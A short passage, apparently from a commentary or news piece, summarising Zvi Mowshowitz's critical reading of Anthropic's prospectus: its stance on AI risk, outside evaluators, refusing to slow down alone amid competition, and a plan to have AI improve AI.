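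Anthropic's prospectus partly supports his complaint. In Mowshowitz's reading, the company plays down both the danger of AI and its willingness to make sacrifices for safety. It will let outside evaluators work inside the company, but will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does too. Its central business plan is to have AI improve AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if that fails. Slowing down alone may achieve nothing, but the first investors had hoped that a lab run by people worried about AI would behave differently under competition. Anthropic has told its new shareholders that it would lose too much by moving more slowly than its rivals.
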